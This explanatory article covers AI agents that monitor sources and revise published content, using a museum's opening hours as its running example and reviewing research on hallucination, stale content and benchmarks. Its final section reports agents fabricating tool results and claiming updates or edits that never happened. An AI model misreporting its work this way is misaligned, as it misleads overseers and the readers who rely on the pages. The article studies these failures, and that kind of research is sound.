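# AI agents that monitor sources and revise published content: how they differ from assistants and where hallucination risk grows

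## What separates an agent that maintains content from an assistant

An AI agent that maintains content is software that monitors a set of sources, compares them with text already published or stored, and changes that text when the two no longer agree. The text might be a company's help pages, the manual for a programming library, an internal wiki or a museum's opening hours. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue or answer the text it receives. The chat assistants most people know use the same kind of model.

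People use the surrounding vocabulary loosely, so it helps to fix it. An *assistant* is an AI system that responds to a person's prompt and leaves it to that person to use the answer. An *agent* pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. A *content agent* is an agent that monitors sources and revises published or stored text with little human intervention. (Verbs like "choose" are shorthand for computation and imply nothing about a mind.)

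A content agent differs from an assistant mainly in the software around the model and the permissions it is given, rather than in the model itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agent products and found that almost all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which also power the best-known chatbots. A single product can cover both uses, with ordinary chat near the bottom of the autonomy scale and a "deep research" mode near the top.

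### A museum's opening hours

Suppose a museum closes at 21:00 on Thursdays, and its visitor page gives that time. In October, the facilities manager puts a notice in the staff folder that Thursday closing will move to 19:00 from 1 November.

A visitor planning a November trip asks an assistant how late the museum stays open on Thursdays. The assistant searches the web, finds the museum's visitor page, replies "21:00" with a link, and stops. The answer is wrong for November, but the visitor can open the link, phone the museum or ask again nearer the day.

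If the museum has a content agent, a scheduler starts it at 2 a.m. on 1 November with a saved instruction to keep the visitor page in line with the staff notices and the ticketing system. The model first outputs a *tool call*, a request to outside software, to list recent notices. The software returns the text of the notice, which becomes part of the model's input. Another call fetches the visitor page, completing the observing part of the cycle.

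The notice gives 19:00 and the page gives 21:00, so the model plans to check the ticketing system and then edit the page. It queries the system and finds that the last entry slot on Thursday is at 18:00, which fits the notice. The agent then replaces the time on the page and publishes the change. The website's software returns a confirmation, and the agent fetches the page again to see whether the new time appears. It does, but the page for school groups still gives 21:00, so the cycle starts over. The run ends when no mismatch remains or the agent reaches its step limit.

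Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes most agents as language models that use tools in a loop, with feedback from the environment at each step and a stopping condition to keep them under control.

### Five differences

An agent's *trigger* is the event or schedule that starts it without a prompt, and mass-market products now offer triggers as a standard feature. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (April 2026) announced that users could save a prompt once and have Claude run it on a schedule, on a call from other software or in response to an event. In its documentation for the feature, since renamed "scheduled tasks", Anthropic gives an example close to the museum's. Once a week, Claude scans recent changes to a program, flags documentation that refers to altered functions, and proposes corrections for an editor to review. Anthropic also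 explains that because nobody is present during the run, the saved prompt serves as the agent's assignment but cannot serve as consent to anything it does along the way.

Planning also differs. The visitor decided what to ask and what to do with the answer, while in the agent's run the model chose the intermediate steps, including checking the ticketing system. Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems like this and uses "workflow" for those in which programmers fix the path in code. A museum could build either. A script that fetches each new notice, has the model rewrite the page and then publishes the result would be a workflow. It would be more predictable, since the model couldn't plan the steps badly, but the rewriting step would carry the same risk of a false sentence.

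An assistant with web search already has a tool, so tools alone do not make an agent. The range of tools still matters because it limits what the system can find out and change. An agent without access to the ticketing system could not have checked the notice against anything. Eight of the 13 business products that Staufer and colleagues examined work through customer databases and record updates; others edit files, run commands or click through web pages.

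Write access is probably the most important difference. The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) describes how the web host WordPress.com introduced it. From October 2025, a connected AI system could read a customer's site and, for instance, list the posts that nobody had updated for a year. In March 2026, the host added 19 operations for creating and altering posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media. Claude and ChatGPT could already connect, and the update gave them permission to change the site. At launch, the agent had to describe each change and ask for confirmation before making it.

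The last difference is what the system keeps between tasks. An assistant may carry nothing over from one chat to the next, although some save notes. A content agent usually has a *store*, such as notes, a wiki or a memory file, that it writes to and later reads from. Even without a store, its results persist. In Anthropic's scheduled tasks, a run normally opens a new session, so the model starts without the previous night's exchange, but the files and pages from that night are still there. On its next run, the museum agent will fetch the visitor page and find 19:00 on it. The agent wrote that text itself but retrieves it the same way as any other source, and errors can build up through such rereading.

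### Degrees of autonomy, and the older bots

No standard definition of "agent" exists. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises the delegated result. Anthropic's definition depends on who controls the steps. Lassiter and Bent grade systems on five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

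Staufer and colleagues needed a yes-or-no rule for their index, so they required a product to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access, make most decisions without continuous user input, and handle loosely specified requests across a range of tasks. A museum agent that dealt only with opening hours might fail the range requirement but could still mislead visitors.

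*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If the museum's web editor is the operator, the editor does the work and asks the model for an occasional sentence. This is close to what *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) means by assistance, where a person keeps control of the process and the technology improves well-defined parts of it. If the editor is the approver, the agent prepares the whole edit and waits for approval on consequential steps. If the editor is the observer, they can read the log and switch the agent off.

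Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that even a capable model with powerful tools can operate at any level. Current products support this view. Site owners who connect Claude to WordPress can decide whether the agent asks before every change or proceeds on its own, according to Anthropic's *WordPress* page. Staufer and colleagues found that chat products were mostly at the lower levels, while deployed business agents often ran at the upper three, triggered by events such as a new email or a database change. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) proposes a different scale, on which higher levels mean less user input and less developer-written code, and warns that people cede more control as systems become more autonomous. The two positions are compatible, since choosing a higher level of autonomy can mean choosing to cede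 control.

A scale based on the user's role leaves out the people who rely on a published page. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. The museum's visitors made no request, so the level describes only how closely the editor is involved.

Systems that watch text and edit it unprompted are much older than language models. Wikis have long run bots that revert obvious vandalism, repair broken links or add dates to maintenance tags. The classic bot follows condition-action rules, taking a set action when an edit matches a given pattern. Lassiter and Bent describe the general design as a reactive architecture, which responds to a stimulus without an internal picture of its surroundings, and they note that it can handle only situations its designers considered in advance.

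Where such a bot belongs on the scale depends on whether one measures how independently it runs or the range of its work. It has a trigger and write access, and it may run for months with no one approving individual edits, which is high autonomy by Feng and colleagues' test. They make the same point with a program that can call only a calculator but runs constantly in the background. By the range of its work, the bot ranks at the bottom. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) labels a system that can carry out a single automated task "restricted autonomy".

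For the museum, the main difference is that a rule-based bot copies claims, while a language model composes them. The bot can copy a wrong closing time from a database and repeat the same kind of error on ten thousand pages, but it cannot produce a closing time that no source contains. A programmer can also predict the bot's mistakes by reading its rules, whereas nobody can predict a language model's next sentence that way.

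### Two ways for a sentence to be wrong

A *hallucination* is output that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its evidence. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, true or not, and later writers extended it to false statements in general.

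The same sentence can be an error under one of these usages and correct under another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When someone asks where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. That reply is an error when checked against the passage but correct when checked against the world.

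A *faithfulness error* is a statement or action that conflicts with what the agent was told, has read or has done. A *factual error* is a statement that conflicts with the world, whether or not the agent's sources support it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction, though its factual category also includes claims that look factual but that nobody can verify.

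In the museum example, the agent makes a faithfulness error if the notice gives a closing time of 19:00 and the agent writes 20:00. It makes a factual error if it correctly copies 19:00 from the notice, but the facilities manager had misheard the director, who had settled on 18:00. A visitor who arrives at 18:30 then finds the doors locked. If the agent instead ignored the mistaken notice and wrote 18:00, perhaps because many museums close then, the page would be right by luck but unfaithful to everything the agent had read. Comparing the page with the notice would flag the correct 18:00 but not the incorrect 19:00.

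Liu and colleagues put this into a definition that forces the choice of yardstick into the open. An evaluator has to specify a reference world $W$ (what counts as true), a view $V$ (the part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source wins when two disagree). An output $y$ in response to an input $x$ is then a hallucination if it contains at least one claim $c$ for which

$$T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false},$$

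where $T$ is a function that marks each claim true, false or unknown. Claims marked unknown do not count against the model. That is stricter than the everyday definition above, which includes unsupported claims, and for published text the wider net seems the better one: a reader of the visitor page cannot tell an unsupported closing time from a sourced one.

The conflict policy deserves more attention than it usually gets. When an assistant's sources disagree, the person asking the question can look at both. A content agent working at night has to decide by itself whether a staff notice overrides the published page, or whether the ticketing system overrides the notice. Unless the museum has set these rules in advance, the decision depends on whatever the model happens to generate.

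Actions can also be unfaithful. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an agent tries to click a "Submit" button on a web page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". Similarly, a content agent can edit the wrong passage or report work it never did. Liu and colleagues distinguish these cases from planning errors, in which the agent has the right information but chooses a poor action. The museum agent would make a planning error if it corrected the visitor page but didn't check the page for school groups. The old 21:00 on that page would then mislead teachers, even though no model wrote it.

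### Acting on a partial view

An agent only ever sees part of the situation it is acting in. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents go wrong, describes this with a standard model from decision theory, the *partially observable Markov decision process*. "Partially observable" means that the agent gets incomplete observations of the true state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

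The model has eight parts, most of which apply easily to the museum. The *state* is the actual situation, which consists of the hours the director settled on, the notice, and the contents of every page. *Actions* are the searches, edits and publish commands available to the agent. A *transition function* gives the odds of each outcome, since an edit usually succeeds but sometimes fails and leaves the page unchanged. The *goal* is an up-to-date visitor page. *Observations* are the texts that tool calls return, and an *observation function* determines which of them the agent gets. A *reward* scores each action, and a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

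Because the state stays hidden, the agent works from a *belief state*, its current internal picture of how things stand. For a language-model agent this picture rests largely on text: the instruction, the tool results so far, any notes from earlier runs. Lin and colleagues write the belief state at step $t$ as $b_t$, the goal as $g$, the plan as $p_t$ and the action as $a_t$, and describe each step by

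$$p_t=\Phi(b_t,g),\qquad a_t=E(b_t,p_t).$$

The functions $\Phi$ and $E$ stand for reasoning and execution. The true state, $s_t$, appears in neither formula. It enters only afterwards, through the next observation,

$$o_{t+1}=Z(s_{t+1},b_t,a_t),$$

which the agent uses, along with its memory, its last action and the reward, to update the belief state. An agent can therefore reason without a flaw and still publish a falsehood, if the picture it reasons from is wrong. The belief state also appears inside $Z$, so the existing picture influences what the agent sees next. If the museum agent's picture has the staff folder as the complete record of decisions, the agent will not go looking for the director's correction in the minutes of a meeting.

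The survey's notion of reward doesn't fit content maintenance well. In the survey, the environment returns an objective score after every action. A museum's website returns only a confirmation that the edit went through, whether the new closing time is right or wrong. Unless someone builds a separate check, nothing in the run shows whether the edit was correct.

Lin and colleagues use "hallucination" more broadly than Liu and colleagues do, applying it to fictitious or erroneous operations at any stage of the loop, including flawed plans. Their scheme is good for locating where an error began, but a count of "agent hallucinations" under their definition will include mistakes that other researchers would classify as planning errors, so figures from the two traditions are not directly comparable.

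### Who meets the error first

The visitor who asked the assistant was the first to read the wrong answer, knew that an AI system had just produced it, and could have checked it in a minute. Readers of the museum's page see a statement under the museum's name, with no sign of the notice behind it or the run that produced it, and they have come to that page to check the facts. Staufer and colleagues make the general point that chatbots often do harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can do harm directly. Lin and colleagues add that errors in a single answer mostly stay local, while an agent's error can pass through several steps and accumulate.

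Existing products already allow a gap between when an agent writes and when a person reads. When Anthropic's scheduled tasks run in automatic mode, a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. If the classifier allows it, Claude publishes a page without asking, unless the user has set a rule requiring it to ask first. A new page stays private until the user shares it, but for a task that keeps a page current, Anthropic advises giving it a page the user has already published.

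These differences don't show that content agents make more mistakes per sentence than assistants. Many people act on a chatbot's answer without opening the link. An agent that runs nightly may check three sources when a hurried visitor would check none, and it may correct outdated opening hours that a human editor would have left up for months. A museum can also have a person approve edits before they are published, which can catch errors only if that person checks them.

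Without that person, the text is published before anyone reviews it. Suppose the agent had published 17:00 as the Thursday closing time at two in the morning. By the time the web editor arrives at nine, a ticket seller's software may have copied the time, a search engine may have indexed it, and the agent may have recorded it in its own notes. Anyone who then checks the page against those copies, including the agent on its next run, will find the same time.

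## Noticing that published content is out of date

The museum agent had an easy case because the notice about Thursday hours was in a folder it checked every night, and the notice gave the day, the new time and the date of the change. Most news reaches an agent in a less convenient form, such as a passing mention in an article about something else or one altered paragraph in a long manual. Something has to start the run, and the model then has to judge whether the information matters to the page, whether the page already has it, and where it belongs. These judgements come before any writing, so mistakes in them carry into the revision even if the model writes faithfully from its source.

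### What starts a run

The simplest approach is to check on a schedule. The software can look through a feed, run a set of searches or compare files at set intervals. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes file comparison in a system that answers questions from scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. A scheduled job can fetch the help documents from shared folders every fifteen minutes. The software then computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if even one character of the file does. If any hash differs from the previous one, the software rebuilds the whole knowledge base. Otherwise, it stops there.

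Comparing file hashes detects every edit to a watched file with no risk of hallucination, but it doesn't show whether the meaning changed. Correcting a comma triggers the same rebuild as reversing a policy. If the policy changes and nobody edits the document, the hash stays the same and no rebuild happens.

Use of the content can also trigger a review. In the on-call support system of *Help Without Being Asked* (2026), a model reads the rest of a conversation after the system has answered a question, compares the outcome with the stored answer, and chooses to keep, delete or update the entry. This can expose an error in a file that has not changed for a year. One unusual case could overwrite an answer that suits everyone else, so the prompt instructs the model to work out how the new case differs from the stored one before it rewrites anything.

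How often an agent should check depends on how fast the facts change. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use a standard formula: if a fact changes at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the probability that it still holds a time $\tau$ after the last check is

$$e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

A plan that an assistant makes now and somebody carries out later can go out of date in the meantime, and so can a page that people read between two checks. If a thousand museum pages list closing times that each change twice a year on average, about 38 pages will be wrong just before a weekly check, and five or six just before a nightly one. The estimate depends on every check catching every change, which is its weakest assumption.

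### Changes that nobody asked about

Current models can find a recent change when someone asks about it. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested what they do when nobody asks. Its opening example is the museum that houses the Bayeux Tapestry, which is closed until October 2027. When a user asks whether the museum will be open, Gemini 3.1 Pro searches and answers correctly. But when a user asks for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, it schedules an afternoon at the museum without checking.

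The benchmark uses deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the training data of all eight models ends. Each event has a direct question ("Is this person alive?") and an indirect one, such as a request for people who could write a foreword, to which the dead person would once have been an obvious answer. Phukan and her co-authors kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person all three times with search switched off. If the model then leaves the person out with search switched on, it has very probably found the news.

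When models used their provider's own search tool, median accuracy on deaths was 40.5 points lower on the indirect questions at low reasoning effort and 27.5 points lower at high effort. On departures from office, the gaps were 18.7 and 15.0 points, perhaps because models treat the holder of an office as subject to change. In 13 of the 15 configurations whose logs Phukan and colleagues analysed, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths came from runs with no search that could have revealed the death, so bad search results were rarely the cause.

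It's debatable how far this applies to a content agent. Its saved instruction is to look for changes, which is closer to the direct question, and a program can go through the claims on a page one at a time because they are written down. But pages also rest on unstated assumptions. For example, a visitor page can suggest lunch at the café across the square without stating that the café is still in business. With a common search tool, more effort raised GPT-5.4's score on the indirect questions about deaths from 35.5% to 94.5%, but using that much effort on every page every night would be expensive.

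### From a news report to a proposed edit

Earlier research mostly assumed that the outdated content had already been identified. In *FRUIT*, Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021) gave a model an outdated Wikipedia introduction together with the new evidence, and had it write the updated version. About 80% of the updates in their data still required the model to ignore some of the evidence. When they inspected the output of their largest model, they found correct, supported updates on 50 articles, unsupported ones on 35, and no update on 14. In *NewsEdits 2.0*, Spangher and colleagues (2024) instead predicted which facts in a news article would later change, using only the article's wording.

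*WiNELL* (Gangi Reddy, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for news and proposes updates to Wikipedia articles for human editors to review. A language model first reads the whole article and writes inclusion criteria for each section, such as biographical background for "Early life" and professional milestones for "Career". Three components then run in a loop. The Navigator searches the web and picks a news report. The Extractor pulls out facts that meet the criteria and assigns each to a section. The Aggregator compares each fact with that section's text and with the updates already collected, then decides whether to ignore it, add it or replace existing content with it. If the fact is trivial or already included, the Navigator changes its query to search for another aspect of the subject.

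Human review can catch only some of the mistakes in this loop. A reviewer can reject a needless addition, but if the Aggregator wrongly ignores a fact, there is no proposal to review.

Whatever is left goes to the editor, a small model that Gangi Reddy and his co-authors trained on past human edits to Wikipedia. They tested it on edits to more than 600 articles, measuring how many of the key facts and how much of the commentary it carried over from the news item.

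| Model | Words changed | Key facts kept | Commentary kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untuned | 110.1 | 95.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 91.3% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untuned | 59.1 | 80.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 49.8 | 91.7% | 18.7% |

The share of key facts kept is a poor measure by itself, because a model can score well by copying nearly everything, as the untuned Qwen model did. GPT-4o kept about as many facts as the tuned Llama model but included almost three times as much opinion. The test is somewhat artificial, though, because many of the original news pages had disappeared or were unreadable. GPT-4o wrote substitutes for them, including the commentary that the editors then had to leave out.

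### What coverage measures

For the end-to-end test, Gangi Reddy and colleagues ran WiNELL on 45 popular Wikipedia pages, in two-week periods through 2024, with only the news from each period. They compared its proposals with more than 1,400 factual edits that people had made to the same pages. GPT-4o split each human edit $h$ into a set of single facts $F(h)$. With $E$ as the set of WiNELL's edits, the score for one human edit is

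$$\text{Score}(h,E)=\frac{1}{|F(h)|}\sum_{c\in F(h)}\ \max_{e\in E}\ \text{Entail}(c,e),$$

where $\text{Entail}(c,e)$ is 1 if the agent's edit $e$ implies the fact $c$ and 0 if it does not. *Soft coverage* averages this score over all the human edits, accepting a match anywhere in the article. *Hard coverage* counts only agent edits in the same section as the human one.

Say a Wikipedia editor adds to the "Building" section of a museum's article that a new wing opened in May, cost €40 million, houses the textile collection and stands where the stables used to be. The agent adds the date and the cost under "Building", mentions the textiles under "Collections", and leaves out the stables. It has matched three of the four facts, so its soft score is 0.75. Two of them are in the right section, so its hard score is 0.5. (Many readers would look for the textiles under "Collections" anyway, so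 a low hard score isn't always a fault.)

WiNELL reached 34.4% soft coverage and 15.4% hard coverage. The paper's text gives soft coverage as 33.2%, but its results table lists that number as section accuracy. Replacing the loop with a single search query reduced soft coverage to 21.5%. Removing the section criteria lowered it only slightly, to 33.0%, but the agent put fewer edits in the right section.

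A version of WiNELL that skipped the search and received the sources that the human editors had cited reached a soft coverage of 62.2%. So of the roughly 66 percentage points that WiNELL missed, about 28 were missed because it didn't find the right source. The other 38 were missed even when the right source was provided, although some of those links may have been dead.

Coverage measures recall, the share of the wanted facts that the agent found. If the agent in the example had also named the wrong architect and invented twenty more details about the wing, neither of its scores would change. The closest thing to a check for such errors is a small study in which five experienced Wikipedia editors judged 100 of WiNELL's proposals. They accepted 68% unchanged and 29% with revisions, and rejected 3%. Those are good results, but an editor can accept a plausible sentence without confirming that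 it is true.

WiNELL searched with GPT-4.1 mini, which is now an old model, and the same design would probably catch more today. Martin and Van Durme (2026), in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring*, adapted its method to a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and also measured precision, the share of claims in the updated text that its sources support. Their adaptation rewrites each section directly from the relevant source documents, with no web search. Their own method adds an explicit check for novelty before writing. It breaks the sources into single claims and labels each one as covered by the document, in conflict with it, or absent from it. Only relevant absent claims go into the rewrite. The method leaves conflicting claims to a person, but no person took part in the experiments, so those claims were left out.

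When updating research reports, the WiNELL adaptation had a precision of 0.62 to 0.69, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for the new method. The new method also incorporated more of the new information, most clearly when old and new sources disagreed (57% against 43%). Sorting the claims first therefore reduced both false additions and missed changes. But 16% to 27% of the claims in its updated reports were unsupported by the sources, which is far too many for a page that nobody reviews.

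### Choosing among many documents

An agent that follows a busy subject can't include everything it finds. Huerta (2026), in *Streaming Knowledge Compilation*, treats this as a budgeting problem. His system, Online WiCER, maintains a wiki that a language model reads before it answers questions. The wiki has a fixed maximum length, and part of it is reserved for recent facts. The system condenses each incoming document to a fact and estimates its *materiality*, that is, how much it is likely to matter. It marks the fact down if the wiki already covers the same event, then adds the best candidates until the reserved space is full. To make room later, it ranks each stored fact $p$ by

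$$\text{priority}(p,t)=\Delta(p)\,e^{-\mu(t-t_p)}$$

and drops the lowest. Here $\Delta(p)$ is the fact's estimated value given everything else in the reserved space, $t_p$ is the time it went in, and $\mu$ sets how fast it fades. At the default of 0.1 with daily steps, a fact loses half its priority in a week. The markdown for repetition can be steep. A made-up headline about Nvidia missing its revenue estimates scored 0.152 when the space was empty and 0.010 when it already held two similar Nvidia items.

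Materiality needs a definition that a computer can apply. In the finance test, an article was material if the company's share price then swung more than twice as much as the average company's over five trading days. Only 7.2% of articles met this definition. The trained scorer had a precision of 0.130 and a recall of 0.583, which means that for every thousand articles, it caught 42 of the 72 material ones and raised about 280 false alarms.

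Huerta argues that this trade-off is acceptable because a false alarm only takes up space until the system drops it, whereas a missed event leaves a gap. That seems reasonable for a private wiki, but on a published page, readers see the sentence that a false alarm produces.

It is also unclear whether the scoring works better than keeping the newest facts. In a second test, on Wikipedia, a subject counted as material when its article was receiving more than twice the average number of edits. That signal appears only after human editors have noticed the news, so it would be little help to an agent meant to detect it first. Keeping the most recent facts earned an average mark of 4.74 out of 5, the same as an oracle given advance information about which facts mattered. Even the standard deviations match, which suggests that both strategies kept much the same facts. In the finance test, the oracle's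 answers got lower marks than answers given without any wiki. Huerta attributes this to the marking model rewarding fluency on events it had no information about. If so, those marks cannot show whether the selection worked.

### When a company's documents change

The most recent evidence comes from a customer support benchmark, *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026). One AI agent, the builder, read a fictional company's documents and staff chats and built a second agent to handle customers' tickets. Over five later stages, new files arrived, existing pages changed and old ones moved to an archive, but the builder received no list of the changes. It had to update the support agent at each stage, and the tickets tested whether that agent followed the current rules.

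Some builders missed changes because they ruled out whole classes of document before reading them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 filtered files by modification date and overlooked newly added ones, and its score dropped sharply. A DeepSeek model dismissed the internal chats as "distractors", although the companies recorded some of their rules in staff chats. For the larger company, an airline with more than 10,000 documents, the organisers made the modification dates uniform and forbade comparison with saved copies. This makes the test harder in one respect than ordinary practice, where a content agent could use hashes like those of the protein archive.

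How a builder stored what it had read also mattered. Some support agents searched the raw documents whenever a ticket came in, while others used notes, prompts or a graph that the builder had compiled. The raw-document designs did 11 to 13 points worse on tickets about changed rules than on tickets about new ones, while the compiled designs did 3 to 7 points worse. This is probably because a raw folder keeps the old playbook next to the new one, while a builder that rewrites its notes replaces the old rule, though it risks damaging something else.

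A few outdated copies did little harm. On one hotel-refund ticket, agents that held three or four old versions of the rule passed all 14 attempts. Agents that had every rule they needed resolved about seven tickets in ten, but that fell to roughly one in three once they held six or more old versions. Missing rules did more harm. Devanathan and colleagues deleted the clause that named the team responsible for audit-log exports, so the agents should have left the field alone or handed the ticket to a person. Instead, the agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket because they sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note.

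Most failures in this benchmark came from support agents that had the right rule but misapplied it or didn't get the necessary details from the customer, rather than from failures to notice outdated content. Each combination of model and design ran only once, so gaps of a few points between builders mean little.

### Wrong dates and similar names

The retired note is an example of old information being mistaken for current information, and searching can produce the same error. Phukan and colleagues point out that when a model looks for the latest public appearances of someone who has died, rather than asking whether the person is alive, the results often date from just before the death and seem to confirm the outdated belief that the person is alive. WiNELL filters by publication date, which removes old articles but not new articles that retell old events.

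An accurate source can also describe a change that hasn't happened yet. The museum posted its notice in October, but the new closing time didn't take effect until 1 November. If the agent had read the notice on 10 October and edited the page at once, visitors would have seen the wrong closing time for three weeks.

Merimi and colleagues tested this kind of judgement with invented plans, such as a dinner booking, and invented notices that might affect them. When the models received only the related notices, Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Ministral 8B abandoned every plan whose disruption would end before the plan began. Another small model, Qwen3-8B, abandoned 94% of the plans whose disruption would start only afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept every plan of both kinds that it was given. In a harder version of the test, a simple rule that needs no model, discarding notices with too late a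 start date, raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%.

A notice may use a different name for something in the plan. A filter that matched notices against the plan's text found only 37.5% of the important notices of this kind. Merimi and his co-authors got better results by having a model write three to eight *watch conditions* at the time of the original decision. These describe events that would upset the plan, and they include other names and things the plan depends on indirectly. For a restaurant, one condition might be a power cut at the substation that supplies its district. Filters using these conditions found 92.2% of the important notices and returned far fewer misleading ones than filters that indexed all the background facts.

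Conversely, two subjects may have nearly the same name. The harder test included a decoy notice for every plan, such as one about a closure at "Clove Fork Annex" when the plan concerned Clove Fork. Given every notice, including the decoys, GPT-6.1 Sol decided all 75 plans correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 96% right and Qwen3-235B got 78.7%. The strongest models can evidently tell similar names apart when the text gives them in full. But staff notices and news reports often shorten names, and then the text may not show which subject is meant. Logan and colleagues avoided this problem by relying on Wikipedia's hyperlinks, each of which leads to one particular article, whereas a notice in a staff folder that says only "the annex closes early on Thursday" has no such link.

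## Errors in actions and in reports of work done

Even after an agent has found a real change and matched it to the right page, it can fail in ways that an assistant can't. An assistant that hallucinates produces a false sentence, but an agent also produces commands that other software carries out and a report of its work, which the museum's web editor may read instead of the full record. The agent can call a tool that doesn't exist, invent an argument, try to click a button that isn't on the page, repeat a finished step, or log a failed update as done.

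A language model outputs only text, even when it uses a tool. The *harness*, the program that runs the model, executes each tool call and returns the result. But a model can write text that looks like a tool's result as easily as it can write a call, and only the harness separates real results from those the model made up.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a harness that let a model write an action and a final answer in the same output. Proprietary models made no tool call in 469 of their wrong runs, and in 462 of those the model had written both at once. The harness gave priority to the final answer, so the run ended before the action could execute, and the answer stated the result the model expected. Among wrong runs, the rate of fabricated tool use ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for a small Llama-based model. Qwen2.5-14B made real tool calls in 61%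 of its runs under this harness, but in 93.5% with an interface built for function calls.

Tools also prevent errors. Most agents alternate between reasoning, acting and reading the result, a pattern called ReAct after the 2022 paper that introduced it. That paper reported fewer hallucinations when a model could look facts up than when it reasoned from memory alone. The museum agent could write 19:00 because a tool had returned the notice. The museum set that time last month, so the model could not have learned it in training. Tools also give feedback, such as an error message when a requested file is missing. Both benefits depend on the tool returning a result and the model using it.

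### Five places where an error can start

The survey by Lin and colleagues sorts agent hallucinations by the stage of the loop at which they occur.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example at the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The plan sounds plausible but is flawed or unsupported | The agent plans to publish first and consult the ticketing system afterwards |
| Execution | The agent treats a step as done when it wasn't, after picking a wrong tool or wrong arguments | It calls an "update hours" function that the website doesn't have |
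| Perception | The observation departs from the actual environment | It reads 17:00 as 11:00 in a scanned notice |
| Memorization | The agent relies on outdated or invented notes, or revises its notes wrongly | It reuses last year's holiday hours |
| Communication | Agents pass inaccurate or invented information to each other | A search agent hands a draft notice to an editing agent as final |

An assistant without tools has no execution stage. Lin and colleagues divide the errors at this stage into *tool selection*, where the agent picks a tool that doesn't exist or doesn't fit, and *tool calling*, where it gets the arguments wrong, leaves them out or makes them up. They trace these errors to four causes. The tool's documentation may be poor, or the model may have seen too few examples of how tools combine. The tool may have changed since the model was trained, so the agent calls a function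 that the website has renamed. Finally, the plan may be impossible with the available tools, but the agent carries on anyway, for example when the saved instruction requires a check of the ticketing system and nobody has connected it.

Lin and colleagues define an execution hallucination as a claim to have completed something that never happened, but both of their subtypes concern how the agent chose or filled in the tool call. If a well-formed call to the right tool fails because a server is down and the agent reports success, the report fits the definition but neither subtype. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of annotated agent runs, handles this better by labelling the action and the later report separately. For example, if an agent with read-only permission tries to edit a title, the attempt gets one label, and if the software refuses and the agent then says it changed the title, that statement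 gets another.

### Freezing a risky moment

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by what the action contradicts. An action can be unfaithful to the task instructions, as when an agent told to fix opening hours also changes ticket prices. It can be unfaithful to the interaction history, as when the agent adds a closure notice that it added three steps earlier. It can also be unfaithful to the agent's observations of the environment, as when the agent fills in a "Thursday" field that the page doesn't contain. This classification is easier to apply than one by stage, because a reviewer can compare the action with the recorded input without working out where in the model's processing the error began.

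Such errors are hard to reproduce because two runs with the same task and starting point soon diverge, and the situation that led to an error may never recur. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved such situations. They altered tasks from six existing test environments, including a simulated software company, to make problems likely, and had agents work on them for tens of steps. They then reviewed the runs by hand and discarded failures with other causes, such as a missed step limit. They kept decision points where the agent's input showed the problem and contained enough evidence for a correct decision. For each one, they saved the model's full input (instructions, history and latest observation). Another model, o4-mini, rewrote parts of some observations to produce more variants.

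In the test, each model gets a snapshot and produces one next action together with its reasoning. o4-mini then judges whether the action is faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. "Incomplete" covers an agent that neither invents anything nor recognises the problem, for instance one that keeps searching for a field that isn't there. With $C$ as the set of snapshots and a utility of 0 for a hallucinated action, the hallucination rate is

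$$HR=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{I}[\text{Utility}(c)=0],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In one snapshot, an agent has to message several employees about their passwords. It has written to Mike Chen and tried to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but the click failed and the screen still shows Mike's chat. A faithful agent would click again. In the original run, the agent assumed the click had worked and sent Mark's message to Mike.

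Hallucination rates for four of the models look like this:

| Situation | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks something the agent has no information on | 32.3% | 37.1% | 32.8% | 40.7% |
| An earlier action didn't have the expected effect | 38.5% | 20.5% | 26.9% | 46.2% |
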